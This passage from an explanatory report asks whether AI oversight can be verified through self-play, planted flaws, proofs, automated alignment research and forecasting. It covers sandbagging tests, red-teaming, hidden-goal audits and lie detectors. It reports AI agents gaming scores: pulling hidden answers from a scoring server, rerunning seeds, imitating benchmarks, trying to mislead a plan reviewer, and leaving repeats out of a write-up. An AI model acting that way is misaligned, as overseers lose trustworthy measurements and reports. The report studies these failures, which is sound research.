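2. The model under study attempts each task twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Another language model rates the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it. It outputs whether the difference is greater than 1.5, followed by the description of the tasks.

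If the replies average 7.8 without the label and 5.9 with it, the difference is 1.9 and the program outputs "True". The description must come after "True" because the overseer trains like an ordinary language model, by predicting what comes next. Once it can predict the description, it can suggest kinds of task on which the model is likely to sandbag. A person can then run the program on those tasks to check.

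As Transluce argues, training data of this kind can never be "wrong", because the program really did produce those outputs. But the outputs don't establish whether the model sandbagged. The ratings come from a model judge, which might rate longer replies higher. The label might also make the model more cautious and its replies less detailed, without the model intending to do badly. The program could also miss real sandbagging. If the model can tell from the tasks themselves that it is being tested, it may do equally badly with and without the label, and the difference would be zero.

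Some questions can be answered without a judge. For example, a program can check exactly whether a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. *PyINE*, by St-Charles, Palmas and colleagues, also avoids the need for a judge by using records of running Python programs as the true labels when testing AI overseers.

Transluce also plans to use RLVR for behaviours that are rare and hard to trigger. The overseer would propose prompts, x, together with the replies, y, that it expects from the model under study. Its reward would be the average of

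log p₀(x) + log p(y|x) − log q(x, y) + λJ

Here p₀ measures how natural the prompt is, and p is the probability that the model under study gives the reply. Subtracting the log of q, the overseer's probability for the prompt and reply together, rewards variety. J is the judge's verdict on whether the reply shows the behaviour, and λ sets the weight of that verdict.

This makes it harder for the overseer to succeed by inventing a reply. In Transluce's imagined example, λ is 5, so the judge's approval adds at most 5 to the reward. A forced reply has a log-probability of about −14, compared with −6 for a natural one, which lowers the reward by about 8, more than approval can add. But the formula doesn't correct the judge's errors, so if the judge mistakes a natural, harmless reply for the behaviour, the overseer still gets the full reward.

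Much of this was still a plan in July. Transluce aimed to have a language model write about 100,000 programs based on experiments in research papers, with 10,000 inputs for each. It set goals for five stages, starting with small models on single tasks. In a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) described initial results that included overseers of up to 1.1 trillion parameters and scaling laws for hard tasks such as triggering a particular behaviour. These are signs of progress, but they don't yet show that such an overseer is better than expert auditors.

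A developer could turn the plan into self-play by having one copy of the overseer write experiments and another predict the results. The developer would need to be careful with the usual reward for problems of medium difficulty. If a program's output is as random as a coin toss, the predictor is right half the time and can never improve, but the copy that wrote the program earns the maximum reward. Running the program many times would reveal the randomness but take more compute.

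The executed answers meet the first requirement when the question is only about what a program will output. They also take fairly little compute, though the sandbagging program needs 40 replies and 40 ratings for each result. New programs are easy to generate. However, the judge makes errors that can be exploited, and a program may not match the original question. Results might also not carry over from one model to the next, because the overseer learns from experiments on a particular model. The benchmarks Anthropic has used to have Claude improve models raise similar doubts.

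### Attackers and defenders

Attack and defence looks more like a game than the other oversight tasks. An attacker writes prompts meant to make a model break a rule, and a defender responds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model learns both roles. It found 17.8% more diverse attacks than an attacker trained against a defender that didn't change. Repeating the same attack stops working when the defender adapts.

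Newer systems differ in how they train the two sides. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) treats the contest as zero-sum, so both sides' rewards can't rise together. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains separate models, and argues that a shared model can learn unwanted behaviors, such as refusing to write attacks at all. It also argues that the two sides' aims aren't exactly opposed, because the defender has to answer harmless requests well, which isn't part of the attacker's goal.

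As in debate, the verdict usually comes from a model, which here judges how harmful a response is. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* uses an outside judge that applies a written policy and scores responses from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (a complete failure). A defender that refused every request would get a perfect score, so a developer also has to reward helpful answers to harmless requests.

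If the judge wrongly marks a harmless response as harmful, the attacker learns to trigger more responses like it. Missing a harmful response may be worse, because the attacker gets no reward for triggering it and isn't trained to look for more. The defender isn't trained to stop producing such responses either, so that kind of harm could persist through any amount of training.

Self-play could still exceed human ability at finding attacks whose success is obvious from the response, since people may struggle to think of such attacks. In disputed cases, the contest fails the first requirement because the judge's verdict depends on how well people wrote the policy and how well a model applies it. Scoring takes little effort and the attacker supplies new tasks, but a policy can also leave out things that matter. The failed defences of KataGo are a reason to doubt that a defender would hold up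 against attackers unlike those it trained with.

### Proofs about a program

A formal proof can give a much stronger guarantee than any of these tests because it can cover every possible input. In a self-play loop such as the one in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, one copy of a model proposes specifications, which are formal statements of what a program must do, and another writes programs with proofs that they meet those specifications.

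As in mathematics, a proof checker gives reliable verdicts, usually with a manageable amount of compute. The proposer can generate any number of specifications, but experience with invented theorems suggests that many would be pointless without some guidance.

The hardest requirement is that the proven property matches what people want. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would fix the specification, but someone has to notice the gap first.

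Gaps are harder to notice in AI safety. A developer might prove that an AI agent can send messages only to approved addresses. The agent could still send something harmful to an approved address, or bypass the restriction if the proof relied on a false assumption that the computer running the agent was secure. It is much harder to state formally that a model doesn't deceive people, since there is no agreed definition of deception that a proof checker could use.

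Self-play could help find gaps in specifications. One copy of a model would write a program that meets the specification but plainly defeats its purpose, and another would revise the specification to rule that program out. For example, if a sorting specification only requires the output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, but a person could easily see that the program doesn't sort the input. This only works for failures that people can recognise, and it can't show that no other gaps remain.

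### Does skill on planted problems carry over?

The main doubt about planted answers is that a model might become superhuman at finding planted flaws without becoming much better at finding natural ones. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021) found that real bugs were significantly harder to detect and fix than randomly inserted ones. Training a second model to choose which bugs to insert gave better results than choosing them at random.

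CriticGPT provides some evidence that skill at finding planted bugs carries over to errors nobody planted. It was trained mostly on planted bugs, but it also beat a comparably trained version of ChatGPT on bugs that contractors had found in ordinary use. McAleese and colleagues then ran it on answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer with its critique, the rating fell substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% includes only answers in which it had reported a problem.

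Self-play results are more mixed. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, self-play outperformed training on human data throughout the experiment on two benchmarks. With simple instructions, however, the bugs the model planted collapsed into superficial one-line changes.

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested the problem most directly in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plant bugs in short Python programs and repair them. The model earned a reward for planting a bug if the bug made a test fail and the model could repair it in some attempts but not all. The researchers measured repairs on 127 new tasks, each with four kinds of bug. The fix rate rose early in training and later fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

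Tests can show that an edit breaks a program, but not that anyone would make such a mistake. Choi and colleagues therefore gave the model 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. They rewarded it for planting bugs that resembled the references, and also had it practise repairing them. They call this anchored self-play.

| Training | Bugs that people planted | AI errors that people edited | Errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Errors by gpt-oss-20b |
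| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Anchored, with references from all four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Anchored, with references from people only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% |

The last two columns are the best test of natural bugs, because those two models were trying to write correct code. References from all four sources roughly doubled the fix rate on these errors, while references from people alone gave little or no improvement. A developer therefore needs examples of the kind of flaw that the model will face, though as few as 50 references were enough for some improvement.

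For hidden goals, it isn't clear where those examples would come from. Researchers have to rely on planted goals, and how they plant them greatly affects how often auditors succeed. In AuditBench, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools, on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. No tool improved the auditor's success rate on the hardest type by more than 2.1 percentage points.

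In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They planted harmless quirks in small models, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One detection method uses a second model to interpret the internal activity of the model being tested. It was right 41.1% of the time on models trained directly to have a quirk, but 16.3% of the time on models that had picked up the quirk by learning from such a model's responses.

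They also mixed the quirk into a model's original training data, which is probably closer to how a natural flaw would arise. Accuracy on these models was only 10.8%. The models were small and their quirks harmless, so the exact figures may not apply to dangerous goals in large models. But the experiment shows that models that behave similarly can differ greatly in how easy they are to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also found that the training method affects what researchers conclude from such models.

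Training an auditor on many kinds of planted model would make it less dependent on any one method of planting, but wouldn't show whether it could find goals that nobody planted. Natural test cases are limited too, because people usually know the answer only if someone has already found the flaw. Trębacz and colleagues point out that their test of known bugs doesn't measure whether a reviewer's new findings are correct. Experts could check those findings one by one, but the developer still wouldn't know how many flaws everyone had missed.

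### When nobody has the answer

A model may have information that it doesn't report and that people can't check. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, named the problem of getting the model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge". In the center's main example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system may have detected that the diamond is gone, but the people still see a diamond.

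If developers train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", they can reward correct answers only when they know what happened. In those cases, a system that reports what it knows would earn the same full reward as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two systems give different answers only when the person is fooled, and then the developers would reward the wrong answer.

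Self-play doesn't solve this. In a simulation, one copy of the system could tamper with the camera while another reported on the diamond, and the developers would know the truth. But success there would show only that the system reports honestly about tampering that developers can simulate. When the real system knows something its developers don't, the first requirement fails because they have no verdict more accurate than their own.

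Developers can plant knowledge in a model, such as a secret word, and test whether a tool can extract it. The experiments with planted quirks are a reason for caution, since knowledge a model worked out for itself might be much harder to detect. Lie detectors face a similar difficulty. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) presents as promising a defence that uses a lie detector to flag suspicious responses when training data is labelled.

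To measure how well a deception detector works, developers have to know which responses were deceptive. On questions nobody can check, they wouldn't know how often the detector was wrong. If they used the detector as the reward in self-play, the model might become more honest, or it might learn to tell the lies the detector misses.

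## Do gains on scored alignment research carry over to problems without a score?

AI agents have found better methods than human researchers have on some alignment problems that a computer can score. There is little evidence so far that this success carries over to problems without a score. The agents worked towards a score rather than learning through self-play, so the results show whether a score is enough to outperform people, but not what self-play might add.

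### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

The most striking gain was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic had assigned nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to the problem. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

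Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, where 1 would match training on true answers. The agents worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Even so, according to Anthropic, they recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

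One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.75, shows how a strong model can learn more than its supervisor knows. The method checks how well each weak label fits the strong model's existing representation of the examples. If the weak model labels one example differently from a group of very similar ones, that label is probably a mistake. The method then trains the strong model on the best-fitting half of the labels.

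The human baseline was modest. The two researchers tuned methods that others had invented, while the agents were free to invent new ones. At eight hours a day, two people would have worked only 112 hours in a week. The agents did far better than a week of competent human work, but this doesn't show that they would beat the best experts.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test data. A better test is whether the methods worked on new tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct, changing only the settings.

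The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much less accurate on code.

Anthropic also tried one of the methods, which had reached 0.78 on the chat task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This wasn't the best method, so the trial doesn't show whether the best one would have failed too. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge, because they only had it choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first. But they also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

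The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak supervisor.
- On code, agents wrote tests and ran the solutions. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were right most often.
- Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
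- Some extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server.

An agent extracted an answer by submitting its predictions twice, changing only one prediction the second time. If the PGR rose, the new answer was correct. On a test with 1,000 examples and a gap of 20 percentage points between the weak and strong models, each corrected answer would raise the PGR by 0.005.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was as low as about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Some of the shortcuts in the mathematics and programming data also worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside to test for generalisation, so such a test can't be relied on to expose shortcuts.

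### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered more of alignment. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small language models. The agents wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A method counted only if the model didn't become significantly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

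Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if there is no improvement on any one of them, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on a single test.

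| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
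| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always improved behaviour in conversations run by the auditing program Petri. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

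This is good evidence that gains on several measures of a failure carry over to other measures of the same failure. But researchers already knew how to recognise all of these failures. Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to optimise. Some failures may also appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment much slower.

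Of the 1,601 runs, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. In 26, agents resubmitted the same model so that noise might raise its score. In 10, they wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 they tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans. Some runs involved more than one of these. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating run. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that was doing the research, made the final check on each suspected case.

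The researchers also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples.

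That result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but the comparison is biased in Sonnet 5's favour because it was optimising for the same audit that produced the final figures, while Anthropic's training presumably had other aims as well.

### Did the agents beat human researchers?

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could use AI to search for papers and write up an idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

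The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents received feedback on roughly 150 methods per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on the model's other abilities. With one round of feedback, the researchers might have fixed some of those ideas.

Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. Suppose 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points. The highest score would be about 8 points above the average by luck alone. The best of five equally good human ideas would be only about 3.5 points above the average.

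So the study supports the claim that a team of agents that can test ideas against a score will probably do better than an experienced researcher's first proposal. It doesn't show that the agents' individual ideas are better, or that the agents would still do better if the researchers could test and revise their own ideas. Chen and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

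Even without better ideas, agents could be very useful because they are cheap. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. In a separate experiment, giving new agents the researchers' ideas as starting points didn't help. Good ideas may therefore matter less when agents can test many ideas, although every agent had first read a survey of published methods.

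### Inventing a method and choosing experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which having a score was not enough for two models to match a training method that people had recently invented. Ordinary RLVR gives a language model a single number for each attempt. The human method, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also uses text that explains why an attempt failed, such as an error message.

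GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the evaluators accounted for slower training and excluded improvements that broke the terms of the task. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a lucky score. This was also the most common kind of cheating among Chen and colleagues' agents. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up.

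Newer models also fell short, even though they seemed to know the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several poor results. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only obstacle.

One test of this kind can't show how the models compare with a typical researcher, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and many researchers with the same budget might have found nothing as good. But it does show that a model given a clear score and plenty of computing power can still fail to match a successful human invention.

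In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that AI had a clear advantage at a different skill, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. They gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, including one kind that involved aligning models against adversarial prompts. A separate coding agent did the programming for both. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the human baseline.

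Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing time each needed to reach the same result. Where the best expert needed 40 hours on a GPU, a model with that advantage would need about 17. Each run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The way the models worked in TasteVal helps reconcile the two results. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. The best ones mostly combined or modified known techniques. None of the experts' submissions had a new component either, so the tasks may not have required one. The models were better than the experts at searching among known ideas, but in Epoch AI's test that was not enough to match a new invention.

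### What happens without the score?

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score on four of the tasks. The models knew that someone would evaluate their work, but not exactly how, and they received no results while they worked. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54 times, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

With only four tasks, these drops were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the experts, because they had seen their scores. Without scores, the models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real results poorly.

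Most likely, losing the score makes a model much less efficient but not useless. These tasks were still easier than most unscored research, because a good score existed and the models only had to guess what it was. Researchers have no such score when they ask whether a model would betray them in a situation they can't safely create.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a part of alignment research that has no score. Models had to pick the better of two proposals for safety research, and the right answer was the one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for a human researcher was 77%. Opus 5, which was about as efficient as the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks, did little better than guessing.

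The sample was small, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points for each model. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions. The gap between models and people may therefore close soon.

But closing that gap wouldn't show that a model's judgment was better than an expert's, because the experts supplied the answers. The experts' agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It reached 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only confident opinions and pairs with clearly different ratings. Experts may not provide a reliable training signal on the closer decisions that this filtering removed.

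### Could better supervision methods remove the need for a score?

Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong supervision will make it possible to train agents on unscored problems. If agents discover a method that works across many subjects, people could do their best to label examples of a task that is hard to judge, such as planning a research project. Developers could then use the method to train a strong model on those labels, and the model might become a better judge than the people who wrote them. Its judgments could be used to train research agents, including by self-play.

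Without a score, it is hard to know whether a method has worked on a new task. The agents' second method did well on mathematics but harmed performance on code, and the researchers could tell only because they had the right answers. A developer working on research planning wouldn't have right answers to check against and would have to trust results from other tasks.

Human mistakes may also be harder to correct than a small model's. The method that drops poorly fitting labels works well if the mistakes are scattered. But if reviewers consistently overrate projects with impressive-looking experiments, their labels would follow a pattern the strong model could easily recognise, so the method would probably keep them. A small model makes systematic mistakes too, and the best method evidently overcame most of them. However, a strong model that learned from human writing is more likely to share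 people's mistakes than those of a much smaller model.

Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of problem could make automated alignment research dangerous even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. This research would end in an overall assessment of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Writing that assessment requires deciding what each experiment implies about a model in real use and how to combine the evidence.

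A conclusion drawn from combined evidence can be badly wrong even when every experiment is sound. Suppose each of ten tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all miss the model when the assumption is false, that chance is at least 5%. Copies of the same AI agent are especially likely to share assumptions.

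Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to notice than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to a model that it is being tested. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment, developers might find out only after deploying a dangerous model.

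Chen and colleagues reply that this concern applies less to their study, since they used benchmarks rather than human judgment to decide whether a method worked. That is fair for the search, but someone still had to judge that the benchmarks measured the right behaviour, and the improved scores can't confirm that judgment.

Researchers could instead train agents on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the agents would become better at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training may not help if the existing tests don't measure honesty well. Debate could break a hard judgment into easier ones, but some of these would still be difficult, and current versions of debate don't work well with pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

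They suggest testing these ideas on problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on finished research whose results the model hasn't seen. Developers could use such problems to check whether an agent trained on scored research had also become better at drawing conclusions and weighing evidence. None of the studies by Wen, Chen or their colleagues included such a test.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate and heads the Alignment Research Center, seems to fall between the hope and the warning. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, a November interview, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

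Christiano's timeline makes the next few generations sound less reassuring. He told Patel there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. In Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during that rapid progress. People would then have to decide whether to trust the solution when they had the least opportunity to check it.

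## Can value judgments be verified?

Some parts of a value judgment can be verified, but probably not which values are right. We can check predictions about an action's consequences against what later happens, and predictions about people's opinions against surveys. AI forecasters roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the future. No comparable check exists for the values themselves, and philosophers disagree about whether one could exist.

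### One decision, four questions

Suppose Tom tells an AI assistant that he has stopped taking the blood thinner his doctor prescribed and plans to manage his heart condition through diet. He asks it to keep this private. His sister, who uses the same assistant to help organise his care, asks how he is doing. Should the assistant tell her what he said?

| Question | What could check an answer |
| --- | --- |
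| What will happen if the assistant tells her, and what if it doesn't? | Later events, but only for the option it takes |
| What would Tom, his sister and other people want it to do? | Asking them |
| Does the assistant treat similar cases alike? | Comparing its answers |
| Is it right to break a confidence to protect someone's health? | Disputed |

Two people may disagree about Tom because they expect different consequences. If one thinks his chance of a stroke in the next year is 1% and the other thinks it is 10%, a good forecast might settle the argument. But no forecast will settle it if they both accept 5% and still disagree about Tom.

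### Forecasts that events can check

A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If the assistant gives Tom a 10% chance of a stroke, it scores 0.01 if he doesn't have one and 0.81 if he does, and lower is better. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p scores on average

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and it lets a developer reward accurate probabilities without knowing the true ones.

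Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained two small models on their own forecasts. Each model wrote two forecasts for each of about 9,400 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and training favoured the one closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, Phi-4's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200. A copy trained with shuffled outcomes reached 0.214, so about a third of the gain didn't come from learning the real outcomes. Progress stopped after five passes through the data. The method is closer to RLVR than to self-play, the paper's term for it, because people wrote the questions.

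Favouring whichever of two forecasts is closer to the outcome isn't a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 30% chance, the lower forecast wins 70% of the time, whether the pair is 20% and 30% or 1% and 2%. Training therefore keeps pushing the forecast down. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training on outcomes can drive forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

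*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score as the main reward. The model searched the news and forecast each event on several dates, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training improved its Brier score on new events from 0.731 to 0.626, but only to 0.668 when it trained on one date per event. (These scores add up the errors for every possible outcome, so they are higher than Turtel and colleagues' scores.) The trained model was still less accurate than the crowd.

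Ye and colleagues also found that a model can learn poor probabilities even with correct outcomes and a proper scoring rule, if the training method distorts the reward. A popular method compares several attempts at the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 20%. The Brier scores of those forecasts vary about four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, so the division reduces the relative weight of the cases where it happens. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training would then pull the forecasts towards about 6%. In their experiments, skipping the division improved the probabilities but made little difference to how often the model picked the right outcome.

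*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a Thinking Machines guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that training on about 10,000 questions raised the open model gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8. Always answering 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. The trained model did marginally better than the best general-purpose models in the comparison, but further training didn't help.

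### Have AI forecasters passed the best people?

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that they were clearly ahead of AI models on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Their Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

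ForecastBench now uses an index where 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect, as Epoch AI explains. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reported 69.3 for the superforecasters' median and 67.7 for its own Foresight-v3, a model small enough to run on one graphics processor. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the company's core method, which trains models on real-world outcomes.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts statistically for the change in questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

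A live contest gives a similar result without that weakness. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. Together, these results support the claim that AI roughly matches the best human forecasters, but not that it exceeds them.

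They also don't show how far outcome training can go. Cassi AI's system searches for information and combines several models' forecasts, and Mantic succeeded in tournaments against people before it tried fine-tuning. Much of the progress seems to have come from better general-purpose models and research tools.

### The road not taken

Slow results are a serious obstacle to training forecasters. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days. A developer who trained only on new events and waited that long for each batch of results would get about seven rounds of feedback a year.

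*OpenForecaster* avoids the delay by using events that happened after a model's training data ends, so the outcomes are already known but aren't in that data. An automated process turned news articles into 52,000 questions. Before cleaning, 40% of the samples contained the answer, and training on them could make the model worse because it learned to look for the answer instead of forecasting.

Few cases like Tom's appear in old news, because their outcomes are private. Even a known outcome is weak evidence about a single decision. Tom might have a stroke after his sister persuades him to take his medicine, or stay healthy without it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a model on one outcome can teach it reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

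The assistant also needs to compare two futures, only one of which will happen. If assistants told relatives mainly in the most dangerous cases, users whose relatives knew might have more strokes than other users, even if telling relatives prevented many. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions about a year earlier, and that experts thought they were still behind superforecasters.

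The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe both outcomes. A developer could run self-play in such a simulator, but Tom's family would be much harder to simulate. A randomised trial of disclosure policies would give better evidence, but someone would first have to judge it ethical.

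### Predicting and satisfying people's judgments

People's opinions are easier to check. Suppose 1,000 people read about Tom and 62% say the assistant should keep his secret. A model that predicted 60% was closer than an expert who predicted 50%. The developer could then give the same people accurate information about strokes, have them discuss the case for a week and ask them again. If support for secrecy fell to 45%, a model that had predicted the fall would have shown some skill at predicting considered judgments.

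A model could become superhuman at predicting what people will conclude after discussing a value question. It might even predict what someone will think next year better than that person can. But if people make a mistake that a week of discussion doesn't correct, a perfect prediction will include the mistake. The result may also depend on which facts and speakers people hear and how long they talk, and someone has to decide which result counts.

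Models can also learn to give answers that people prefer. The usual approach gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

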